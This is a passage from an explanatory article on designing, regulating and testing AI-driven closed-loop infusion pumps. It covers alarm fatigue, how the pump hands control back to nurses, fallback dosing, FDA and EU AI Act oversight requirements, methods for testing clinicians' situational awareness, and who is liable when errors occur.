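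According to the FDA, an alert meant to control a risk counts as an alarm condition, and the manufacturer should evaluate it with the rest of the alarm system. Calling the alert a notice doesn't exempt it. A quiet notice should become an alarm if nobody has responded by the time the patient's safety margin is running out. For the insulin patient, that would be some time before 18:00, when the pump is due to reach its maximum rate.

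### Why the pump can't announce every change

ICUs already have too many alarms. Mamdani and colleagues cite a study in which ICU staff dealt with an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. Infusion pumps produced 9.6% of them, or about 52 per patient in a 12-hour shift. Only 7.6% of the pump alarms, about four of the 52, indicated a real problem, compared with 36.2% of alarms from all devices. Staff who hear this many false alarms respond less to all alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue. Mamdani's expert panel agreed unanimously that the top priority for AI in this area should be ensuring that only clinically meaningful alarms sound.

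The number of alarms per infusion varies widely between studies. *Evaluating IV smart pump infusions and alarms in health systems* (Armistead, Giuliano and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 1.06 across 62 million infusions at 107 US hospitals, with no alarms in about 70% of infusions. *Intravenous smart pump alarms in everyday hospital use* (Nyarko, Giuliano and Vital, 2026) found 4.65 at one American medical centre, and 28.6 in its neonatal intensive care unit. The centre used a single model of pump, and the two studies may also have counted infusions differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that its nurses had a heavier alarm burden than most.

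Most of these alarms concern the equipment. Blockages between the pump and the patient, air in the line, finished infusions, and blockages above the pump made up 86.5% of the medical centre's total. In *Beyond Monitors* (2025), Nyarko and Giuliano describe the number of technical alarms unrelated to any change in the patient as unacceptably high. A technical alarm can still matter, since a blocked line may mean that the drug is leaking into the tissue or not reaching the patient at all. But some alarms could probably be removed. Armistead and colleagues found in 2026 that alarm patterns differ between types of drug. Antibiotics, for example, produced more than their share of "door open" alarms. A hospital could therefore look for unnecessary alarms drug by drug.

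These figures come from ordinary pumps, and Mamdani and colleagues knew of no smart pump with a built-in AI algorithm when they wrote in March 2026. But an AI-driven pump would still have alarms for blocked lines and empty syringes, and the AI would add its own.

Announcing every rate change would make the problem much worse. Six closed-loop infusions that each changed every five minutes would add 72 announcements an hour to the 45.5 alarms, and nearly all of them would report that a pump was working normally. *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (Marwitz, Giuliano and Su, 2019) found that clinicians already override most smart pump alerts. Many of those overrides may be correct, but they also make overriding a habit.

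### How early should the warning come?

At some point the pump will have to return control to a clinician, which is called handback. The SAM project breaks handback into four questions: when to hand over, to whom, with what information, and how. In its worked example, the patient's glucose isn't responding well enough to insulin, and the pump predicts that it won't be able to control the glucose level. It puts an alert on the patient's electronic record, sounds an alarm and requests that the nurse take over.

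Sujan and colleagues ask whether the pump should warn clinicians only once it has failed or much sooner, so that they can prepare. They favour a "graceful handover", timed to suit the clinical situation and what people can realistically do, but they don't say how many minutes that requires. The time budget below is invented and assumes a nurse who is busy nearby.

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
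|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Reach the bedside | 2 | 3 |
| Understand the problem | 3 | 6 |
| Act | 2 | 8 |

A five-minute warning would run out while the nurse was still working out what had happened, but a fifteen-minute warning would leave seven minutes to spare.

The pump has to warn the nurse while the nurse can still prevent harm. For insulin, this is earlier than one might expect, because a cut in the rate takes 30 minutes to have any effect. If cutting the insulin were the only option, the pump would have to warn the nurse 38 minutes before glucose became dangerously low. Injected glucose works much faster, so a 15-minute warning could be enough if the nurse has glucose available.

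Allowing three minutes to notice the alarm and reach the bedside is fairly realistic on average. In *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system*, a study of hospital inpatients, nurses took an average of 1.8 to 2.5 minutes to respond, depending on the alarm type. ICU staff can be much quicker. In *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, James Waterson and Arkadiusz Bedner, who work for the pump maker BD, measured how long staff took to restart interrupted infusions of noradrenaline and similar drugs. The median was between 7.5 and 17.5 seconds in every type of unit.

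A safe warning time also has to allow for slow responses. Some of the restarts that Waterson and Bedner measured took over 13 minutes. *Quantifying the Impact of Infusion Alerts and Alarms on Nursing Workflows* (2021) covers 745,641 infusions at four hospitals, where 8% of alarms took more than four minutes to resolve. A nurse who needed 13 minutes to reach the bedside would finish after 18 minutes, which is too late even with a 15-minute warning. These studies can't show how long it takes to understand a handback, because someone can often restart a pump without working out what dose the patient needs.

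If a good summary cut the time needed to understand the problem from three minutes to one, the nurse would finish after six minutes, still too late for a five-minute warning. A nurse who could read the summary on a handset while walking to the bed might finish in five, just in time. Saving two or three minutes could matter a great deal for noradrenaline, which has a half-life in the blood of two to three minutes. It barely matters for insulin, since glucose falling by 4 mmol/L an hour drops by only 0.2 mmol/L in three minutes. For the insulin patient, the main benefit of a summary is that the nurse is less likely to misunderstand the problem and do the wrong thing.

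Warning even earlier leads to more false warnings, because predictions are less accurate further ahead. Suppose that a pump loses control ten times in 1,000 patient-days and predicts all ten (these numbers are invented too). If it warns five minutes ahead, it also gives five false warnings. At 15 minutes it gives 40, and at 30 minutes it gives 190.

The five-minute warnings are right two-thirds of the time but come too late to be useful. Only 5% of the 30-minute warnings are right, compared with 7.6% of pump alarms today. Of the 15-minute warnings, 20% are right, and a false one occurs once in 25 patient-days, which nurses could probably tolerate. The pump could also give a quiet notice at 30 minutes and sound the alarm at 15 only if the forecast has not improved.

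A false warning does less harm if the pump keeps controlling glucose until a nurse takes over. If the pump stopped at every 15-minute warning, patients would lose good automatic control 40 times for no reason.

### Who takes over, and what they need to know

The alarm should go first to the patient's own nurse, who is usually closest and can change the insulin at once. Sujan and colleagues raise the possibility of texting doctors who are away from the bedside. These doctors can't reconnect a sensor, but they may be the right people to work out why a patient suddenly needs so much insulin. So the pump could text the doctor when the patient has stopped responding to treatment, and leave equipment faults to the nurse. If nobody accepts the alarm within two minutes, it should also go to the nurse in charge.

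The FDA also says manufacturers should consider how quickly the user can react, what training they need, and whether they have access to the necessary programming. For example, an agency nurse with no login for the pump could arrive within a minute and still be unable to change the rate.

The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, a guidance page by the SAM team, describes what the nurse can review at handback: the reason for the alert, the pump's insulin dosing history, and its projection of what will happen next. The FDA's similar list for a device that has stopped automatic control includes the amount of drug given, vital-sign history, the reason for the change, and how to fix the problem.

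Suppose the insulin patient's glucose sensor comes loose at 14:05. A message based on both lists might read: "Glucose sensor disconnected 14:05. Last reading 8.0, steady. Insulin now fixed at 3 units an hour, down from 6. 20 units given in four hours, 3 still to act. Feed recorded as running. Take a blood glucose now and reconnect the sensor." A nurse could read this in about 20 seconds. The message leaves out kidney function, the past week's doses and the model's confidence, which the nurse can look up later.

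Sujan and colleagues point out that when one clinician hands a patient to another, the two collaborate and negotiate rather than just pass on information. A nurse can't negotiate with a pump in the same way, but the design can leave room for some negotiation. If the pump can still control the glucose, the nurse should be able to take over now or let it continue for ten minutes while they finish with another patient. Control should pass only when a named person accepts it, and the screen should then show that person's name. Otherwise a nurse could easily silence the alarm and assume a colleague had taken over, while the colleague assumed the nurse had.

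### What the pump does while nobody answers

A pump that has lost its sensor can't stay in automatic mode until a nurse arrives, so it has to enter a fallback mode. The FDA describes one in which the device keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined level. For the insulin patient, the choice of level matters a lot. Before the sensor came loose, the feed and the stress of the illness were together adding 9 mmol/L an hour to the patient's glucose, with 4 of that coming from the feed. The table shows how each fallback rate would affect glucose once the rate had taken effect.

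| Fallback rate | If the feed is running | If the feed has stopped too |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 6 units an hour | Steady | Falls by 4 mmol/L an hour |
| Halve to 3 units an hour | Rises by 4.5 mmol/L an hour | Rises by 0.5 mmol/L an hour |
| Stop the insulin | Rises by 9 mmol/L an hour | Rises by 5 mmol/L an hour |

Staying at 6 units is ideal if nothing else changes, but the accident that dislodged the sensor may also have dislodged the feeding tube. Halving the insulin rate looks like the best compromise. At worst, glucose would rise from 8 to 12.5 in an hour, which is much less dangerous than falling to 4. For noradrenaline, keeping the last rate would usually be safer, because halving it could make blood pressure collapse within minutes. Manufacturers therefore have to choose a fallback for each drug.

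Some systems can avoid a fixed rate. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* reports a 48-hour trial in critically ill patients. When sensor readings were unavailable, the software switched to hourly reference measurements of glucose and continued to direct both insulin and dextrose. No patient's glucose fell below 4 mmol/L. This fallback is gentler than a fixed rate, but someone has to supply a measurement every hour, so it would not help a patient whose alarm nobody had answered.

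Sujan and colleagues mention that the self-driving car company Waymo has argued for removing the human driver because people can't react quickly enough. An ICU can't remove the nurse, but a designer can choose a fallback that stays safe for half an hour instead of five minutes. That may well protect patients more than anything that speeds up the nurse's response.

Clinicians are also most likely to mistake the pump's mode during fallback. To prevent this, the words "not automatic" should stay on the screen, larger than the glucose reading, until someone deliberately restarts automatic control. Silencing the alert or reconnecting the sensor should not remove them.

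### Going back to automatic control

The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for details of any treatment they gave while automatic control was off, before that control resumes. Suppose the patient's glucose reached 12 mmol/L while the sensor was off, and the nurse injected 5 units of insulin by hand. Those 5 units will eventually lower glucose by 7.5 mmol/L, to 4.5. If the pump restarts ten minutes after the injection with no record of it, it will respond to a glucose of about 12 by giving more insulin.

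Sugar can cause the opposite problem. In Amrein's study, one patient's glucose peaked at 33 mmol/L after staff treated a dangerously high potassium level with 20% dextrose. An adaptive pump with no record of the dextrose could respond to such a peak as if the patient had severe insulin resistance, and keep giving too much insulin after the sugar was gone.

So the pump needs a short list of answers before it restarts:

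- any insulin that staff gave by hand, and when
- any sugar by another route, including drugs dissolved in dextrose
- whether the feed is running
- any new drug that affects glucose, such as a steroid
- a fresh blood glucose result, to check the sensor against

The nurse should not have to answer any of these to take control from the pump. The FDA says a device in fallback mode should not impede a user trying to take over safely, so switching to manual control should take only one press.

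Each question also adds to the nurse's work. Only 12 of the 51 nurses who returned Amrein's questionnaire said the system reduced their workload, which the researchers attributed to frequent sampling and a lot of documentation. A pump linked to the patient's record could save time by filling in most of the answers for the nurse to correct, but a nurse in a hurry may confirm a wrong entry without reading it. The pump should therefore probably prompt the nurse every time about the feed and any insulin given by hand.

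### Shift changes and several pumps

As with the noradrenaline, a nurse who starts work at 19:30 may assume that an insulin rate of 7 units an hour is normal for this patient. At a change of shift, the screen should therefore open on the past 12 hours, with the 10:00 rate of 4 units clearly marked. It should also list the day's quiet notices, with the name of the nurse who responded to each and the reason they gave. An entry such as "Dose up by half, doctor informed, new antibiotic at 16:00" would save the night nurse from working out again what changed and why.

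The pump can also avoid some badly timed handbacks by giving notice early. If it forecasts that insulin will reach the maximum at 19:45, it should notify the day nurse, who knows the patient, by about 18:45. By 19:45 the day nurse may have left, and the night nurse may not have examined the patient yet.

Alert rules that work for one pump can fail when a nurse has a dozen. If a nurse has two patients on six closed-loop pumps each, and each pump gives a quiet notice once every four hours, the nurse gets 36 notices in a 12-hour shift, or one every 20 minutes. Many of them will have the same cause. For example, worsening sepsis could lead the pumps to raise both insulin and noradrenaline. A single notice that both have risen since 10:00 would interrupt the nurse less than two separate notices and give a better clue to the cause.

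Alarms from different pumps also need to be prioritised. On the BD pumps in Waterson and Bedner's study, the blockage alarm sounds the same whether the drug is an antibiotic or noradrenaline. They recommend a central system with distinct signals for critical drugs, though their employer presumably has a commercial interest in selling one. They cite a neonatal unit where infusion alarms fell by 56% and reaction times to alarms on critical drugs fell by 31% after it introduced central monitoring, but the unit also changed its environment at the same time. Sujan and colleagues similarly suggest adopting the methods that industrial control rooms use to prioritise alarms. For closed-loop pumps, it would be most useful to rank alarms by how many minutes remain before someone has to act.

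Mamdani's panel goes further and proposes monitoring on a mobile device, so that clinicians would not need to check the bedside so often. This would help nurses decide which patient to see first, but if it replaced bedside visits, they would miss what they learn there.

Suppose two of a nurse's patients need a handback at the same time, and both pumps give 15 minutes' warning. If the nurse takes eight minutes to deal with the first patient, two to reach the second, three to understand the problem and two to act, that uses all 15 minutes, and any delay would make the nurse late for the second patient. The second pump should therefore alert a colleague as soon as the nurse accepts the first alarm, without waiting the usual two minutes for an answer.

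## How can makers and hospitals test whether clinicians stay aware?

Nobody has tested the screen and alerts proposed for the insulin patient, and a sensible design can still fail with real nurses. Sujan and colleagues point out that few studies have followed healthcare AI in use, and that these generally found a smaller improvement than earlier tests on stored data suggested. A manufacturer therefore has to test the nurse and the pump together.

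### The FDA's 2023 guidance

The FDA published draft guidance on closed-loop devices in December 2021 and the final version in September 2023. The guidance does not bind manufacturers or the agency, and the word "should" in it means only that the FDA suggests something. The law does require manufacturers to have a documented process for controlling the design. A manufacturer that ignored the guidance would presumably still have to explain why to the FDA, which decides whether the pump can be sold.

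The guidance names four hazards of automation: complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and loss of skill. Manufacturers usually do human factors testing in simulation, where they can cover every critical task. The FDA warns that this may not be enough, because errors caused by automation are hard to predict until people use the device in realistic conditions. It suggests considering tests during actual use, and asks manufacturers who run clinical studies to record how users respond to faults and fallback modes.

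The most useful recommendation is that if the instructions tell a nurse to recognise an unsafe situation and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard, not just write that "the nurse will monitor the patient". But the guidance doesn't specify how many nurses have to succeed or how quickly.

Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that companies asked for technical changes to the draft guidance. BD wanted more examples of the devices it covered, GE wanted it to mention sensors drifting out of calibration, and Medtronic wanted it to mention sensor failure. The FDA made changes in response to all three.

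The American Society of Anesthesiologists suggested grouping devices by factors such as the robustness of their sensors and the "observability" of the system, and matching precautions to the risk. It also argued that the operating room would be a particularly safe place for closed-loop anaesthesia because an anaesthesia provider is always present. The provider's presence should speed up the response to an alarm, but someone can be in the room without following the infusion. By the same argument, an ICU would call for more caution because the nurse may be with another patient.

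### What the FDA has added on AI

In the 2023 guidance, the agency gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the patients in their data represent those the device will treat. It also recommends that manufacturers discuss the design and test plan with it in advance.

A later draft, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers AI devices more broadly. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, it makes recommendations on design, development, deployment and maintenance. It also has an appendix on evaluating usability. In July 2026 the guidance was still a draft, and an FDA agenda listed the final version on the B-list, for lower-priority documents.

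Under the FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes to its AI software when it applies for clearance or approval. It can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

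An update that improves dosing can still make the nurse's mental model of the pump wrong. Suppose the pump used to cut insulin gradually when glucose fell, and a new version cuts it to zero at once. A nurse who learned the old behaviour may think the pump has failed. The 2023 guidance recommends instructions for checking the device's modes and safety features after an update, but these checks don't test whether nurses understand the new behaviour. A manufacturer could also ask a group of nurses to predict the new version's next infusion rate, and retrain users if the predictions were poor.

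### The standard for closed-loop controllers

IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. The FDA recommends following it or an equivalent method. The clauses that the FDA cites cover usability, alarms, fallback modes, data logging and the disturbances a controller must handle.

The standard also defines measures of how the controller responds, such as response time, settling time and overshoot. For example, if a pump is lowering glucose from 12 mmol/L to a target of 8 but lets it fall to 7, it has overshot by 1, or a quarter of the intended change. A pump could do well on all these measures even if the nurse did not understand what it was doing, so tests of awareness fit naturally under the standard's usability requirements. The standard also discusses the user's mental model, and the FDA wants the instructions to explain the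 device well enough for the user to understand when it is reaching its limits.

### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

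An AI-driven infusion pump would almost certainly be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body must assess the device. The EU's medical device rules require such an assessment for closed-loop systems, which they give as an example of the highest-risk class. A closed-loop pump with fixed rules may fall outside the Act, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

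The oversight duty doesn't apply to pumps yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments dated 8 July 2026, postponed it. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as automation or convenience. This exclusion seems unlikely to cover dosing software, though a manufacturer might argue that it does. Under Taylor Wessing's interpretation, AI remains high-risk if its failure would endanger health, and dosing software may well be a medical device itself.

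Device makers wanted to avoid answering to two sets of rules. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe objected that medical devices had not received the exemption given to industrial AI. The Commission can still limit duties under the Act that duplicate those in the device rules. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that in December 2026 the Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicated requirements. The committee also wanted hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Its position is not yet law.

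The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they have to take measures to support that literacy. Neither this duty nor Article 14 sets a time limit for nurses to notice a failing pump.

### How to measure awareness

Researchers can measure awareness by pausing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking the clinician questions. Endsley developed the best-known version of this method. For the insulin patient, researchers might test perception by asking the nurse "What is the insulin rate now?" and comprehension by asking "Why has it risen since this morning?" To test projection, they might ask the nurse to predict what the pump will do if the feed stops.

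A pause tests what a nurse remembers, so a nurse who has forgotten the rate but knows where to find it may score too low. Questions can also change what the nurse does next. Most nurses would probably check the feed after being asked about it.

Researchers can avoid both problems by planting a fault and timing how long the nurse takes to act. But the average time can mislead because it leaves out nurses who never find the fault. If five of ten nurses find it in ten minutes with one screen and the other five never do, the average is ten minutes. A second screen with which all ten find it in 15 minutes would look slower, although it is much safer. Researchers should therefore report how many nurses acted before the patient came to harm.

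Eye-tracking can help explain why a nurse missed a fault, although it can't establish what the nurse understood. A nurse who never looked at the insulin rate may need a more prominent number or more time. One who looked at it for several seconds and carried on may have trusted the pump too much or misunderstood the number.

Researchers can measure how well clinicians take over from the pump, as well as how quickly. Two nurses might both stop the pump after ten minutes, but only one might allow for insulin that has yet to act. Researchers can compare them by how long the simulated patient's glucose then stays in a safe range.

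A trust questionnaire can miss differences in how well clinicians detect faults. Suppose nurses rate their trust in the pump at an average of 4 out of 5 with either of two screens, but 20 out of 40 detect a fault using one screen and 34 out of 40 detect it using the other. Asking about trust after each scenario is still useful, because calibrated trust should fall when the pump has missed a stopped feed and hold up when it has correctly given an unusual dose.

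### An example of a test

The test below is an illustration with invented numbers and pass marks. It checks whether nurses notice when the pump is wrong and whether the fuller screen described earlier helps.

The researchers recruit 80 ICU nurses from several hospitals, including some who have rarely adjusted insulin by hand. The nurses receive the same training as the pump's future users, as the FDA recommends. A random half use the fuller screen, and the rest use a comparison screen that shows only the mode, glucose, its trend and the current insulin rate. Both versions have the same dosing software and alarms. With 40 nurses in each group, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of nurses would find the fault with one screen and 80% with the other.

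Each nurse looks after two simulated patients, so that the nurse can't give the pump full attention. The pump is real, but a computer model of the patient supplies its glucose readings and responds to its insulin. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* argues that limited animal and clinical studies may not test closed-loop devices thoroughly enough. A model also lets the researchers test all 80 nurses on the same fault without endangering anyone.

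| Scenario | What happens | Pass mark for the fuller screen |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | The feed stops and the glucose reading sticks at 8 mmol/L | 38 of 40 nurses cut the insulin or give glucose within 30 minutes |
| Unusual but correct dose | An infection worsens and the pump raises insulin by half | No more than 4 of 40 nurses lower the dose |
| Handback | The sensor comes loose and the alarm sounds | 38 of 40 nurses keep glucose between 4 and 12 mmol/L for the next hour |
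| Pause | The screens go blank | Nurses answer 80% of questions correctly at each of Endsley's three levels |

The test introduces the hidden fault after 90 uneventful minutes, before any alarm or question, because either would put the nurses on guard. As in the earlier examples, true glucose falls to 4 mmol/L an hour after the feed stops, and a cut in insulin takes 30 minutes to work, so a nurse who relies on cutting it has 30 minutes after the feed stops to do so.

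The fault has to be one that nurses can detect from the clues available. In both groups, the feeding pump is visibly off and the glucose reading never changes. The fuller screen also shows "feed running", which a nurse can see is wrong. If nurses with the comparison screen find the fault as often as those with the fuller screen, the extra information has not helped nurses find this fault.

The test includes a scenario with the correct dose so that the manufacturer can't pass just by making nurses suspicious of everything. Some nurses will have just found a real fault, so this scenario probably exaggerates how often nurses would override a correct dose on a ward.

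Passing the test would still leave a lot of doubt about how often nurses miss faults. If 38 of 40 nurses succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%, and even if all 40 succeed, it could be as high as about 7%. The nurses would also know they were being tested and would meet a fault far sooner than on a ward. A second glucose sensor could therefore protect patients better than relying on nurses to notice when a single sensor is stuck.

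### Training with failures

The FDA says training should cover what each mode does, how to leave automatic control, and how to tell when the pump is nearing its limits. It also suggests it may be important for trainees to experience complacency, automation bias, loss of awareness, failed alerts and rare emergencies in practice sessions.

For example, a nurse could supervise a simulated pump for five patients with no faults, then miss a stopped feed with the sixth. A recording could show that the nurse last looked at the feeding pump 50 minutes earlier. Seeing the recording would probably be more convincing than a lecture on complacency, although the FDA doesn't say how long the benefit lasts. If the nurse is also going to take the manufacturer's test, the training has to use a different fault, or the test may show only that the nurse remembers the one from training.

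Hospitals should include manual dosing in the practice sessions too, to limit skill loss.

### Why one session is not enough

People's behaviour can change over weeks of using an algorithm, but most trials ignore this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, and only 51 dealt with this possibility.

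They separate the effect on the first use (the immediate effect, $\delta$) from the change that comes with repeated use (the habituation effect, $\Delta$). Together these make up the total effect, $\tau$:

$$\tau = \delta + \Delta$$

Suppose 50% of nurses find the hidden fault with the comparison screen, at the start and again eight weeks later. With the fuller screen, 80% find it on the first day, but only 60% do after eight weeks because many have stopped reading it. The immediate effect is +30 percentage points, the habituation effect is −20, and the total effect is +10. A test run only on the first day would show three times the benefit that remains after eight weeks.

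Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which is how people's performance changes when they lose the algorithm after getting used to it. If 40% of the nurses could find the fault after going back to the comparison screen, the skilling effect would be −10 points. Researchers could measure the pump's own skilling effect by asking nurses who had used it for six months to adjust insulin by hand and comparing them with nurses who had never used it.

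Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating these effects with a trial in which some people have the algorithm throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. For the pump, this design would have to be part of a clinical study, with the faults planted only in simulation. Each nurse should encounter the hidden fault only once, so the test at eight weeks would need another 80 nurses.

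Their method needs some changes to suit a closed-loop pump. It assumes that an algorithm affects patients only through a person's decisions, but a pump also affects them directly. The method is therefore better for measuring what the nurse does, such as finding a fault, than for measuring patients' glucose levels. It also assumes that one person's use of the algorithm doesn't affect another's decisions. Nurses on the same unit talk to each other and take over each other's patients, so it would be better to assign whole units at random.

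### Choosing which failures to test

A test can reveal problems only in the situations its designers thought of. Designers can use functional resonance analysis, human reliability analysis and bow-tie analysis to find situations to include. The stopped feed shows how these three methods differ.

Functional resonance analysis, which Furniss and colleagues used to map infusion work, might uncover a sequence like this one. A porter arrives early to take the patient for a scan, so the nurse stops the feed before recording the change. The scan ends sooner than expected, and a colleague restarts the feed. Everyone has acted reasonably, but the pump's record of the feed has been wrong twice. The method is good at finding such combinations but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

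In human reliability analysis, analysts go through a task step by step and identify what a person could get wrong, how likely each error is and what makes it more likely. Suppose a nurse forgets to record a stopped feed once in 20 times, and a colleague who checks independently overlooks the omission once in ten. Both fail once in 200 times. But if the colleague accepts the nurse's record without checking half the time, both fail about once in 36 times. The method shows how much depends on an independent check, though the accuracy of the result depends on the estimates.

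A bow-tie analysis diagrams one dangerous event, such as the pump giving more insulin than the patient needs. The event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the safeguards in between. The diagram could show that the dose and the low-glucose alarm depend on the same sensor, so one stuck sensor would make both unreliable. But it may make a nurse's hourly check look as dependable as a mechanical stop, even though nurses may check less often over time.

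Functional resonance analysis is probably a sensible first step because it draws on what nurses actually do. A bow-tie diagram can then show where a nurse is the last safeguard, and human reliability analysis can examine that nurse's task in detail.

### What to monitor after introduction

Once a pump is in use, its log can reveal problems that the tests missed. The FDA recommends recording changes of mode, dose adjustments, clinicians' interventions and everything that users enter. A hospital could use the log and its own records to review each month:

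- how long handbacks waited before someone accepted them
- how long pumps spent in fallback mode or at their maximum rate
- how often the pump's record of the feed disagreed with the patient's chart
- whether later glucose results supported each override
- how long the dose had been wrong before each episode of low glucose

A senior nurse could occasionally ask a colleague at the bedside what the insulin rate is, why it changed and what the pump will do next. This would take about a minute, and nurses would answer more honestly if the hospital didn't use the results to discipline them. Counting overrides is not enough, because a drop in overrides can be a bad sign as well as a good one, and a log can't show what a nurse understands.

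One hospital may see too few failures to notice a trend. Ten pumps running day and night complete 7,300 twelve-hour shifts a year. At one serious fault per 500 shifts, the hospital would have about 15 faults a year. If nurses miss one in ten, they would miss one or two a year, and an increase to three could easily be chance. Hospitals therefore need to share their data with each other and the manufacturer.

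### Who answers for an error nobody at the bedside could see?

Suppose a nurse's colleague gives a patient dextrose without recording it. An adaptive pump misclassifies the resulting rise in glucose as insulin resistance and later gives too much insulin. The screen shows a normal glucose and a plausible dose until shortly before the patient has a seizure. The nurse checked the pump on time but had no way of knowing about the dextrose.

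Holding this nurse responsible would be unfair, because people are responsible for an error only if they had a reasonable chance to notice and prevent it. The manufacturer should answer for a pump that can make this mistake without warning anyone. The hospital should also answer for the error if it never connected the pump to the patient's record or ignored earlier reports of the problem. The colleague who forgot to record the dextrose also made a mistake, but a safe system has to cope with such a common omission.

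In practice, the nurse may still get the blame for being the last person to touch the pump. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The pump's instructions could add to the blame on the nurse, because the FDA recommends that they describe the user's responsibilities, and a manufacturer could write that the nurse must monitor the patient at all times.

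The manufacturer's test results would be useful evidence for judging whether a nurse who missed a fault was careless. If half the nurses in the test missed a similar fault, it would be hard to argue that a nurse who missed it on a night shift was careless. However, 38 successes out of 40 in a simulation wouldn't prove that a nurse with other patients should have caught it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured patient claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving the manufacturer was at fault. It does not govern whether a hospital or professional regulator may discipline the nurse.

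The pump should also record what it displayed and when. A log of only doses and button presses would show investigators that the nurse didn't intervene, but not whether the screen displayed any reason to intervene.
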